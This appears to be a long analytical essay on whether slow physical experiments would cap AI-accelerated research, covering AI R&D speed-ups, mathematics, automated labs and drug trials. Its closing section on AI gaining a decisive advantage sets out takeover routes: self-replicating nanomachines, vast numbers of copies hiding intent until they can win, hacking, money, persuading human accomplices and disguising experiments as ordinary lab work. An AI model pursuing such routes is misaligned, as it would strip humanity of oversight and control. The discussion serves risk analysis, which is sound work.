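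Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent AI R&D from accelerating further over the next year. Outsiders cannot check this finding. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the redacted material included the analysis of bottlenecks.

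Cotra, who now works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, read the results as showing that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the threshold requires progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI to be a plausible cause of the increase. Earlier the same week, Anthropic had said in a securities filing only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra also calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. This assumes that no limit on experiments slows progress during that year, which is the point in dispute.

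OpenAI's figures measure activity more than progress. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that its researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments, but warned that overall progress would probably not speed up as much because research has many potential bottlenecks. In its research organisation, AI agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for each human workday. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that this counts how long the agents run, whether or not they discover anything.

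A second set of OpenAI figures, published in November, shows that the agents' performance is still uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of trained models. The heaviest users among the researchers spent up to $23,000 a day on coding agents. Forethought's scenario supplied the copies' computing power separately, but a real company has to divide its chips between running agents and running experiments.

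In December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in what models can do. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, including some that were the most capable at the time. Yet Kaplan also calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both statements can be true because the first concerns training the finished model, while the second also covers the experiments researchers ran to find the algorithms. A company can therefore make great progress without larger training runs and still be short of computing for research.

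The evidence from 2026 makes the lowest elasticities hard to believe. An elasticity of 0.5 implies that AI research could never go more than twice as fast with the same computing power. If that were true, agents that still fail many tasks should not have brought Anthropic close to the limit, unless extra experiments caused much of the speedup. The same evidence would fit a limit of six or thirty times, or no limit at all.

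### Chemistry, biology and engineering

Laboratory science lacks most of the features that make AI research easy to speed up. A better algorithm can shorten the next AI experiment, whereas biologists with a better theory of ageing still have to wait for their mice to age. AI researchers can also copy an experiment exactly, record everything that happens, and run a smaller version first. Chan and colleagues expect AI to improve fastest in fields with such quick, checkable feedback, and suggest that progress in biology may have to rely on feedback that is slower, noisier or more expensive.

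Even AI research involves some waiting. Chan and colleagues note that large training runs can take three months or more, so if each new model needed such a run and had to help design the next, a company could produce at most four generations a year. Developers can avoid part of this wait by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained, or by finding algorithms that reach the same ability with less training, whereas a biologist who follows treated patients for ten years has no equivalent of either option.

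One researcher in Forethought's interviews said that robotics, protein folding and the control of fusion reactors all need real-world data, which would arrive extremely slowly compared with the thinking available. The researcher suggested that the best use of the copies might therefore be to design laboratories that give faster physical feedback. The formula supports this suggestion. In a field with an elasticity of 0.5, multiplying thinking by 900 only doubles research effort, but tripling the number of experiments as well raises it to almost six times the original level.

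AI research is harder than chemistry in one respect. Its most informative experiments may have to grow with every generation of models, whereas a chemist can test a new compound in the same size of flask as the last one. If frontier experiments turn out to be essential in AI research, that would not show they are essential in chemistry, though they might be in particle physics, where new questions often require larger accelerators.

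The comparison works best where experiments are short and the main shortage is of equipment. Many chemical reactions take minutes or hours, so a company with more machines could run far more of them, much as an AI company can run more experiments with more chips. Engineering varies more. Designers of electronic circuits can do most of their testing in reliable simulations, so their work closely resembles AI research, but an engineer who needs to know how a new alloy will corrode over twenty years is in much the same position as the biologist. Biology ranges from experiments on bacteria that divide in under an hour to studies that follow people for decades, so no single elasticity could describe it.

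The twofold speed-up at Anthropic therefore can't be used to estimate the speed-up in other sciences. It could still affect them indirectly, since faster AI research would produce more capable AI chemists and biologists sooner. These AIs might choose better experiments from the start, but Chan and colleagues caution that even AIs better than people in every field may not greatly accelerate technology, because running experiments, setting up supplies of specialised materials and complying with regulation all take time.

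## Mathematics and the laboratory sciences in 2025 and 2026

If physical tests limit research, better AI should speed up mathematics much more than chemistry or biology. Mathematicians can find and check proofs entirely on a computer, but chemists and biologists eventually have to run experiments. A wide gap between these fields did open in 2026. But mathematics suits AI for other reasons too, and some laboratories became much faster.

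### Mathematics at machine speed

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), by the LessWrong writer djbinder, ranks open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them. By early December 2026, mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the top 100 within six months, more than in the period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four. The new rate is about seventy times the earlier average.

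The number of famous problems solved is only a rough measure of progress, since one new theory may matter more than ten answers. But among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. AI's success therefore did not come mainly from counterexamples, which would suit a fast searcher because a single one refutes a conjecture.

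The degree–diameter problem is a smaller case that is easier to follow. The goal is to find the most points a network can have if each point has at most a given number of links (the degree) and can reach every other point in at most a given number of steps (the diameter). With three links and two steps the answer is ten, because a point has three neighbours, each linked to two more, and 1 + 3 + 6 = 10. For most larger numbers nobody knows the answer, so mathematicians keep a table of the largest networks found so far for 126 combinations of degree and diameter.

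DeBardeleben counts 192 new records in this table between January and 7 October 2026, about two every three days, spread over 80 of the 126 combinations. Earlier record-keeping was incomplete, and DeBardeleben does not claim to have shown that AI caused the increase. Still, AI has an obvious advantage here because a computer can check a network of a thousand points in less than a second, and the result can guide the next attempt immediately.

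Mathematics also lets many copies work at once. OpenAI used as many as 10,000 agents to prove that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. The agents took 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). If all 10,000 worked throughout, they did about a hundred years of work in total. Credit for the method is in dispute, so that total may not include all the thinking behind the proof. OpenAI also gave an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems. DeBardeleben reports that the model produced 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, and that an average result took the equivalent of three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

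Mathematicians now have more proofs than they can read. In Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), an essay based on interviews with ten of the company's researchers, Thang Luong calls this "proof indigestion". This backlog delays human understanding, but an AI can build on a theorem as soon as a computer has checked the proof.

### More ideas than anyone can test

*Conjecture Machines*, a Google DeepMind paper, mainly covers sciences in which computers can't check the results. It argues that AI agents have made it much cheaper to produce ideas and search for solutions, while testing them remains slow and expensive. Automation helps, according to the paper, but can't speed up the natural processes that experiments depend on.

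The essay opens with the microbiologist José Penadés, whose team at Imperial College London spent most of a decade working out how some superbugs spread antibiotic resistance. In 2024 Penadés described the problem to Co-Scientist, Google DeepMind's research agent, without revealing the team's unpublished answer. Within two days it returned five explanations. The one it ranked first matched the team's finding that the superbugs take tails from viruses and use them to enter new hosts.

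Comparing a decade with two days is uneven because Co-Scientist only proposed the explanation, while the team also gathered evidence for it. A 2023 paper by Penadés and colleagues about the theft of viral tails also gave the AI an important clue. Still, a correct guess at the start would have spared the team many experiments on wrong ideas, saving years by Google DeepMind's estimate.

Gary Peltz of Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring. He chose two candidates and Co-Scientist chose three. In tests on human liver cells, two of the AI's choices worked and neither of Peltz's did. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because if two of the five drugs worked, both would be among the AI's three by chance 30 percent of the time.

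Another research agent, Robin, built by the nonprofit FutureHouse, identified a possible treatment for a common cause of blindness. Blekhman writes that both Robin and Co-Scientist did in hours what would take a team weeks or months of reading, refining hypotheses and interpreting data. All the time saved was on work done before or after the experiment itself.

DeBardeleben calls the general pattern a "scarcity inversion". As machine reasoning becomes abundant, scientists run short of good judgement about which questions to pursue, access to the physical world, evidence strong enough to support a claim, and institutions with the authority to act on it. This scarcity is relative, so progress could still be very fast. If scientists could produce a thousand times as many ideas and run ten times as many experiments, experiments would be scarcer relative to ideas but still ten times as numerous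 as before.

The best data on scientists' own experience come from *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. It combines 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised AI models, and a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. About 44 percent of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years towards later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection, and 41 percent said they had a larger backlog of untested hypotheses. Hall points out in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the researchers recruited participants through online panels, which may have attracted too many frequent users of AI.

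The survey supports the sceptical argument less strongly than these two figures suggest. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) reports that physical experiments or data collection limited nearly a quarter of the scientists, and about a third of those in the physical sciences and engineering. Most scientists named some other limit, even in the fields that depend most on equipment. A backlog of untested hypotheses can also grow while testing gets faster, if new ideas arrive faster than they can be tested. The survey did not measure the quality of the waiting hypotheses, although Mihai Codreanu told Gamble that many seem worth considering.

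The scientists reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. In a 45-hour week, that would make their work at most 1.2 times as fast. Nearly half of those who saved time spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking the AI's output. At this level of use, most laboratories are still far from the limit of what faster thinking could do for them.

Annalisa Pawlosky, who works on Co-Scientist, told R&D World in 2025 that the limit was moving from running experiments to choosing them. This fits the survey, because a laboratory with a thousand proposals and room for ten tests is short of both equipment and judgement. If better judgement raised the share of useful tests from one in ten to five in ten, the laboratory would get five times as many useful results from the same equipment.

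### Other reasons for the gap

Mathematics differs from biology in several ways, so comparing them does not show how much of the gap comes from slow experiments.

One difference between mathematics and the laboratory sciences is that a computer can check a proof exactly. Even an unreliable AI is therefore useful, because it can make a thousand attempts and keep the one that works. Developers can also train the next model on the successful attempts. A thousand hypotheses, one of them right, would be of little use to a biologist who had no way to tell which.

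Outside mathematics, AI is not yet a good substitute for such a check. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) describes an experiment that invited the scientists who wrote 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science to judge research ideas that AI had derived from their own papers. Of those invited, 6,749 took part. Automated judges agreed only weakly with their ratings. A small model trained on the ratings did up to 27 percent better than leading models and came close to the consistency of human reviewers, so people can improve this kind of judgement without speeding up experiments. But the ratings were opinions about untested ideas.

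Mathematics and the laboratory sciences also differ in the training data they offer. Google DeepMind attributes AI's skill at programming partly to the enormous amount of available code. Published mathematics contains most of what a reader needs to follow an argument, but laboratory papers leave out much of the practical knowledge, such as how to keep a difficult cell line alive, and scientists seldom publish failed attempts.

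Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench* helps to distinguish the limits set by missing knowledge from those set by slow experiments. The company asked seven AI models to search, entirely by computation, for materials that conduct heat well but not electricity, which chipmakers could use to cool stacked chips. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, found an average of four promising materials per run, but only one material from all seven models had a plausible recipe. The models could calculate which materials should be stable but mostly could not work out how to make them. Slow experiments did not cause this shortfall, because the models had not run any.

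Some of the gap between mathematics and the laboratory sciences may close simply because more people try to use AI in laboratories. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied 1,819 academic scientists who used ChatGPT and found that reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's research messages. AI companies, meanwhile, have put much effort into famous mathematical problems, which make good demonstrations.

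### Automated laboratories

In an automated laboratory, software chooses the experiments, machines run them, and the results guide the next choice. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) describes a visit to one of the best known, the A-Lab in Berkeley, where robots mix powders, bake them and examine the resulting materials. The lab works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. Running day and night instead of 40 hours a week explains only a factor of about four. The rest presumably comes from handling many samples at once and moving between steps without delay, since automation doesn't shorten the time a powder needs in the oven.

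The robots still need human help when they can't recover from a jammed rack, a spilled sample or an ingredient running out. Work stops, and a graduate student gets an alert, sometimes in the middle of the night. The student can log in remotely to look through the cameras and try to fix the fault.

Researchers at the A-Lab have also had trouble establishing what it made. In a 2023 paper in Nature, they reported that the laboratory had tried 355 recipes in 17 days and produced 41 of 58 target materials, although only 37 percent of the recipes worked. Outside chemists doubted that the materials were new and that the measurements supported the claims. The dispute lasted about two years, and the journal eventually published a correction.

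Biologists have automated some of their experiments too. *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes how OpenAI connected its model to the robots of Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company. The companies wanted a cheaper way to make proteins in a mixture of cell extracts and chemicals instead of living cells. GPT-5 designed the mixtures, the robots tested them, and the model used the results to design the next batch. Over six rounds, the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures and cut the cost of a standard test protein by 40 percent, from $698 to $422 a gram.

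If each test took eight hours, running 36,000 of them one after another would take 33 years. The project needed only six successive rounds because the robots could run about 6,000 tests in each. The first three rounds took two months, or nearly three weeks each, although the reactions take less than a day. Most of that time was therefore not spent waiting for the chemistry, and better organisation could shorten it. People still had to prepare the chemicals and load them into the machines. The result covers only one protein, and without a comparison using the same robots and simpler software, it is hard to know how much GPT-5 contributed.

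Google's researchers got results from far fewer experiments. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World* (Schmidgall, 2026) describes how the team used Gemini to grow semiconductors one molecular layer thick. A furnace turns the ingredients into vapour, which settles on a surface, and small changes in temperature or gas flow can spoil the result. Published recipes often fail on different equipment, and this furnace was home-built. Gemini adapted the recipes to it within minutes, and three semiconductors each grew at the first attempt.

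Haozhe Wang, whose Duke University laboratory worked on the project, says in *一个材料科学家，敢把实验室交给AI* (孙滔, 2026) that students had expected to spend months more on trials. This is good evidence that knowledge and reasoning can replace experiments, as Yudkowsky and Soares argue. But other groups had grown these materials for years, so Gemini could draw on their successes, and nobody ran a parallel search without AI to see how long it would have taken. Wang also says that people remained essential to the process.

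The same team gave Co-Scientist the harder task of designing a safer way to make an MXene, a layered material. The furnace produced a layered solid with some of the right features, but the researchers still have to confirm how its atoms are arranged.

In *Hypothesis-Driven Autonomous Materials Synthesis with Multimodal LLM Agents*, Takahara, Nishio and colleagues (2026) had AI agents grow thin films of lithium cobalt oxide, a battery material. The agents tested conditions they expected to fail as well as ones they expected to succeed, which helped expose mistakes in their explanations. After 18 experiments, they had made highly crystalline films and found that the best temperatures lay in a narrow range, from 650 to 690 °C. An AI that only looked for a good sample could have stopped earlier but would have learned less about what to try next.

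Chemists are also beginning to automate the invention of reactions. *Google DeepMind and Molecule.one develop new chemical process with AI* reports that the two organisations invented and confirmed a process "near-autonomously" in 31 days. The process turns common chemicals into types of structures useful in drugs, most of which do not appear in two large commercial catalogues. In an earlier project with OpenAI, described in Molecule.one's *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery*, each run of the reaction took 18 hours. A chemist could complete at most 41 such runs in 31 days one after another, but Molecule.one can run many side by side because each test uses only millionths of a litre. A month is therefore enough time in this kind of chemistry for a fairly long chain of experiments, with many tests at each step.

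Cost may be a greater obstacle than speed. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that automated laboratories can be prohibitively expensive. Google DeepMind notes that the US National Science Foundation has committed $100 million to a national network of these laboratories, and argues for more public money. An AI with enough money could buy more machines, but someone would still have to build and install them.

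### Experiments that are hard to automate

Zou says that automation is so far mostly limited to some kinds of chemistry, and that animal experiments are much harder to automate. Animals differ from one another, need care, and often take weeks or months to show an effect. DeBardeleben adds that automated laboratories work best with standard samples, procedures and instruments. They help less where scientists depend on large shared facilities, expeditions or one-time events.

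The list of feasible experiments is growing, though. Physicists study sheets of material one atom thick, which they traditionally peel from crystals and stack by hand under a microscope. *Qumus* (Shi, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system built to do this work. The Quantum Insider's *AI-Run Robot Lab Creates Graphene and Builds Quantum Devices* (2026) reports that the system operates the equipment, analyses the results and corrects mistakes with little or no human help. In December, Beijing Daily's *我国科学家实现二维量子材料异质结“AI造”* (2026) described a Chinese robot that stacked graphene sheets at the precise angle needed for superconductivity.

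An AI agent can also take measurements on such materials once someone has made them. In *Autonomous Quantum Transport Measurements of 2D Semiconductors by an AI Agent* (2026), the agent chose the voltages and magnetic fields, analysed each result and continued until it had answered a list of questions. A human expert had first refined its instructions using existing data. The agent took some measurements at a hundredth of a degree above absolute zero. A refrigerator usually needs a day or more to get that cold, and although an agent can plan around this wait, it can't avoid it.

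These projects suggest that delicate handwork is a temporary obstacle. Slow growth, slow disease and rare events are likely to remain obstacles for much longer, because better robots do not change them.

### Old measurements in place of new ones

An AI can sometimes avoid an experiment by learning from similar past experiments. The most successful example is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. Finding one shape in the laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold compares the sequence with related sequences from other species and looks for positions that tend to change together, because these are often close together in the folded protein.

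*Introductory Notes* (2026), the opening essay of an issue of *Dædalus*, reports that Google DeepMind has released more than 200 million predicted protein structures, and that over 3.3 million scientists have used them. In 2008, Kelly ridiculed a scenario in which an AI worked out protein folding within hours. AlphaFold can now predict many individual structures faster than that. But its developers trained it on about 170,000 structures that laboratories had measured and deposited in a shared database since 1971, and have released more than a thousand predictions for each one.

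AlphaFold's predictions vary in reliability. When Google DeepMind first applied it to the human body's proteins, it produced high-confidence positions for 58 percent of their amino acids. Some of the rest are in regions with no fixed shape, and others are in proteins with too few known relatives for a good comparison. Drug designers also need to know things that a protein's shape doesn't reveal, such as what happens to a patient when a drug blocks the protein. No database of those effects is comparable to the 170,000 protein structures used to train AlphaFold.

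Hurricane forecasters still need new measurements, because each forecast starts from the latest readings by satellites, buoys and aircraft. AI helps them get more from those readings. Google DeepMind trained its hurricane model on a reconstruction of decades of global weather and on records of nearly 5,000 tropical cyclones from the previous 45 years. AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reports that the model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. Forecasters therefore gained about a day of warning from data collected mostly for other purposes.

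Michael Lowry, in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026), found that up to 6 September an AI model had predicted storms' paths better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, by as much as 30 percent five days ahead. Axios' *2025's AI-fueled scientific breakthroughs* (2025) reports that Google's 2025 general weather model produced forecasts eight times faster than before, letting forecasters explore more ways the weather might develop. Researchers can check a five-day forecast after five days, so they quickly learn whether a new model is better.

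AlphaFold and the hurricane model both depended on large collections of comparable measurements, which took about half a century to build. In fields without such collections, an AI would have to make the measurements itself or persuade people to make them, although it might need far fewer than people happened to collect.

### Where a simulation is enough

Robots that learn to walk get most of their practice in simulation. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues simulated thousands of four-legged robots at once on a single graphics chip. The robots learned to walk on flat ground in less than four minutes and on rough ground in twenty. The researchers then used what the simulated robots had learned to make a real robot walk.

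Today's AI models can build some of the simulations themselves. In *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics*, Rao (2026) describes how Google's model controlled a four-legged robot with an arm. The robot had to step on the pedal of a rubbish bin and throw away a drinks can. The model first made a virtual copy of the bin with moving parts and practised the new skill on it.

Simulation works well for teaching robots to walk because physicists have known the laws of motion for centuries and engineers can measure a robot's weight and dimensions. Developers usually don't know the floor's exact friction, but they can vary it in the simulation so that the robot learns to cope with a range of surfaces. Reed objected that an AI in a data centre can't tell whether success in its simulation means success outside. For walking, developers can find out within minutes by testing a real robot, and the thousands of hours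 of practice before that test need no physical robot.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes "virtual cell" models, which aim to predict how cells respond to drugs or genetic changes without laboratory work. However, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested several leading models in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*. In one test, the models predicted what happens when researchers alter the activity of two genes together. None did better than adding up the effects of altering each gene separately.

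Newer models will have more data and may do better. But cells have no known equivalent of the laws of motion, so biologists still need experiments to learn which details a simulation can leave out. After enough of these experiments, a virtual cell could spare later researchers many similar ones, much as AlphaFold has done for protein shapes.

### AI-designed drugs in human trials

Drug companies have used AI long enough that its effect on drug design can be compared with its effect on the trials that follow. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a target protein and to design rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs and is usually fatal within a few years. The company took about 18 months to go from choosing the target to nominating a drug candidate.

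*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a mid-stage trial in which 71 patients received the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. The amount of air patients could forcefully breathe out rose by an average of 98 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by an average of 20 millilitres on the placebo. Each of these groups had fewer than twenty patients, so the difference could shrink in a larger trial.

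The treatment took 12 weeks, but the trial began in 2023 and Insilico did not announce the main results until November 2024. Finding patients, treating them at different times and analysing the data took up much of that time. AI could shorten some of this work. The next stage would be harder to shorten, because trials of drugs for this disease usually follow patients for a year to see whether they lose lung function more slowly.

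Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, has gone further. It is only partly an AI-designed drug, because its developers combined machine learning with physics-based simulation. In December 2025 the drug company Takeda announced that the pill had succeeded in two late-stage trials. Doctors made the main comparison after 16 weeks of treatment, but the announcement came about two years after the trials began.

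Longer follow-up can also overturn a promising result. Recursion, another company that relies heavily on AI, chose an existing compound, REC-994, to treat malformed blood vessels in the brain. After a year of treatment, scans suggested that the malformations might be shrinking in some patients. Later results did not confirm this, and the company abandoned the drug in 2025. Analysing the first year's scans faster could not have shown how the patients' brains would look later.

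Suppose that finding a drug candidate usually takes four and a half years and AI cuts this to 18 months. If trials still take seven and a half years, the whole process shrinks from twelve years to nine, making it only 1.3 times as fast. AI could save more time by reducing failures. If a company tests drugs one after another and 40 percent succeed, it will need 2.5 attempts on average to get a success. With an 80 percent success rate, it would need 1.25 and wait half as long, even if each trial took the same time as before.

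Early evidence on whether AI reduces drug failures is mixed. In *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) counted 21 successes among 24 drugs that had completed the first stage of trials, which mainly tests safety, well above the usual rate. In the second stage, which begins to test whether a drug works, four out of ten succeeded, about the same as for other drugs. The numbers are small and cover trials completed by the end of 2023, before today's models existed. They suggest that AI had become good at designing molecules that pass safety tests, but not yet at predicting which of them would help patients.

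## Whether an AI would need new experiments to gain a decisive advantage

Slow experiments would limit how fast an AI gained power only if every good route to power depended on them. A company that wants to cure Alzheimer's disease has to test treatments in patients, however long that takes. An AI seeking power would have more choice. It could pursue a technology that needed years of testing, or look for methods that people had already tested or that gave results within minutes.

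### Machines that nobody has built

Writers debating whether an AI could gain a decisive advantage through new technology have mostly used one example, which resembles the scenario Kelly mocked in 2008. Yudkowsky imagines a superintelligent AI with only an internet connection. It designs self-copying molecular machines, gets people to make the first ones, and uses them to build everything else it needs. AI today depends on people for chips and electricity, which gives them some chance to notice and correct a problem. They would lose that chance if an AI could replace them within days.

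The LessWrong post *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* disputes how quickly a superintelligence could build molecular machines. It accepts that a superintelligence could learn from much less data than people need, but argues that it would still need some. An experienced engineer can often design a circuit board that works the first time, because manufacturers have already measured how each chip on it behaves. Molecular machines have no similar stock of well-understood parts. Physicists know the laws that govern such parts, but exact calculations for anything so large are impractical, so someone would have to make the parts and measure them. The post suggests that, with a little cooperation from the rest of the world, an AI's operators could delay the machines by years and use that time to study AIs far more capable than they are.

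Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the same reasoning would have led a sceptic in 2008 to say that even a superintelligence couldn't solve protein folding. AlphaFold, which is not a superintelligence, later predicted the shapes of most proteins. His reply is a fair warning against confident claims of impossibility. But AlphaFold learned from measured structures, and the author objects that nobody has made the equivalent measurements for new molecular machines. The author adds that proteins are made from a few standard building blocks, and that knowing a protein's shape isn't enough to tell what it does.

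Another commenter defended Yudkowsky, arguing that people must constantly check their reasoning against the world because they make many mistakes, whereas a mind that rarely erred could go much further between checks. It could also choose designs that work despite gaps in its knowledge. The commenter quoted Eric Drexler, a pioneer in the study of molecular machines, on how engineers built bridges long before anyone could calculate the stresses in them. Engineers now add safety margins for whatever they can't predict. An AI could also try several designs at once and would need only one to work. The author answered that engineers find such designs by experiment too, as they did with transistors, and that even 10,000 simultaneous attempts would fail without the missing data.

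The number of designs an AI would need to try depends heavily on how accurate its predictions are. Suppose a machine has 100 new parts and works only if all of them behave as predicted. If each prediction has a 99 percent chance of being right, a design has a 37 percent chance of working, and at least one of ten different designs would almost certainly work. If each prediction has a 90 percent chance, there is only a 23 percent chance that even one of 10,000 designs would work. Safety margins would improve these odds. A mistaken belief that affected every design would worsen them, because all the designs would fail together.

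In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, another online answer accompanying their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that living things prove such machines are possible, since algae are microscopic, run on sunlight, and can double in number in less than a day. The example doesn't show how many experiments an inventor would need, and evolution produced algae only after an enormous amount of trial and error. Yudkowsky and Soares's best guess is that inventing the technology is mostly a thinking problem and that testing would not take very long.

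They give little evidence about how long testing would take, and the sceptics argue more convincingly that the first attempt wouldn't succeed. But a series of attempts might take months rather than decades. Yudkowsky and Soares also say that their main argument doesn't depend on the guess. They believe humanity would lose to a superintelligence even if no such technology were possible, and the takeover story in their book doesn't include it.

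### Numbers and existing means

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the funder Open Philanthropy, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AIs could win by outnumbering people, without being much cleverer than them. He assumed that training the first human-level AI would take 10³⁰ operations, and that running one copy would take 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computing power used for training could then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds (about 300 million years), or 300 million copies for a year each. That many copies would equal about 6 percent of the world's working-age population. They could earn money to rent more chips, and do research that let each chip run more copies.

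The result depends heavily on how much more computing it takes to train an AI than to run it. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each. If a human-level AI took 10²⁶ operations to train and Karnofsky's other figure were right, the same calculation would give about 32,000 copies, closer to the staff of a large company than the population of a large country. Developers could run more copies on the other chips they have, but they would have to take those chips from other work or buy more.

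Karnofsky asks whether AIs could defeat humanity if they worked together, leaving aside why they might want to. He expects companies to help them greatly by using AIs throughout the economy, perhaps even to operate robots and weapons, because it is profitable. The AIs would mostly behave well until they had a real chance of winning. Meanwhile they could earn money, gain human allies through promises or threats, and acquire property and servers that nobody could easily shut down.

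This route needs few laboratory experiments but a lot of feedback from people and institutions. The AIs would have to learn whether their allies were reliable, whether anyone had detected a deception, and how governments respond in a crisis. They could learn much of this in ordinary jobs, which would also give them the practice that Reed says an AI in a data centre lacks.

AIs could not rehearse a takeover, so a first attempt might fail and alert people, as *Limits to Learning* argues. Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts they would be enough, because people in civil wars and revolutions start fighting quickly once they see an opportunity. But the comparison also supports the view that a first attempt might fail, since many revolts fail because their leaders misjudge their own support or the government's strength.

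Attacks on software give much faster feedback than physical experiments. An attacker can often test an idea on a private copy of a program and see the result in seconds. Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, mentions in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that the US government temporarily restricted exports of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 because it was so good at hacking. Real networks are less predictable than private copies, though, and a failed attack may alert their owners.

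Some ways of making money also involve little waiting. An AI could test a trading strategy on decades of past prices before risking anything, although large trades change the prices they depend on. An AI that started a business would have to wait for customers to decide whether they liked its products. Money brings power only if someone will sell the AI what it needs, and large or unusual purchases attract attention.

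### Persuasion

An AI that could talk people into helping would need less equipment of its own. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament, elite debaters and professional fundraisers. Participants in the main experiments rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text for about 14 minutes. The debaters, who included four world champions, moved these ratings 8.3 points further than a neutral chat did, and AI moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

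In a separate experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by nearly 7 pence, and AI raised it by 21 pence.

Most of AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can deliver. It wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. AI limited to roughly human length and speed did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of factual claims in a conversation also predicted its effect better than the number of accurate ones.

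The models did not need to experiment on people first, because researchers had already done so. Hackenburg and colleagues told the models to persuade by providing information, which had worked best in earlier studies. They also based the fundraising instructions on earlier studies. An AI trying to improve these methods could hold thousands of conversations at once and see the immediate effect of each within 15 minutes.

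Lasting effects take longer to measure. After five to ten months, AI's effect on participants' opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. Neither AI nor human persuaders had a detectable effect on donations after about four and a half months. An AI trying to change opinions permanently might have to keep talking to people, and it would need months to learn whether repeated conversations had a lasting effect.

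Some decisions, such as approving a payment, need only a moment's agreement. But the participants were paid volunteers discussing public questions with a stranger, and persuading an official to betray an employer is presumably much harder. An AI would also risk exposure even if it needed only a few accomplices. If one person in a thousand agreed to help, recruiting a hundred would mean approaching 100,000 people, and the other 99,900 could report it.

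### Laboratories and factories that people provide

An AI would not have to hide its experiments if people wanted the results. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* describes a first stage of rapid growth in which AIs direct human workers, followed by fully automated robot factories and eventually nanotechnology. It roughly estimates that the first stage could increase physical output tenfold, because better guidance might make workers twice as productive, better management might make organisations three times as productive, and the number of people doing manual work might double.

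If people willingly helped an AI, the experiments themselves would still take as long, since cells would grow no faster. But the AI would get the results as part of its job, using equipment that other people had paid for, and would not lose time hiding the experiments. Companies had already connected AI models to automated laboratories by 2026. People might fail to recognise dangerous research if the same experiments also had ordinary uses.

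*Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process* argues that an AI probably could not disguise much of the research this way, because unrelated experiments reveal little about molecular machines. As a precaution, it still suggests keeping AI out of biotechnology laboratories and watching for experiments that a takeover would require. Companies have not kept AI out of these laboratories. The paper also predicts that the argument will weaken over the coming decades, as more automated factories and better robots reduce the human help an AI would need to run its own tests.

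### A lead over rivals who also have to wait

Whichever route an AI or its developer took, slow experiments would delay its rivals too, and so might not reduce its relative advantage. In Luuk's simulations, longer tests slowed both agents by about the same factor, so the more intelligent one kept its advantage.

Suppose two developers start with the same technology, but one does research at today's normal pace and the other goes ten times faster. After one year, the fast developer has made ten years of progress and leads by nine. After two years, it has made 20 years of progress, and the slow developer would need another 18 years to reach the same point.

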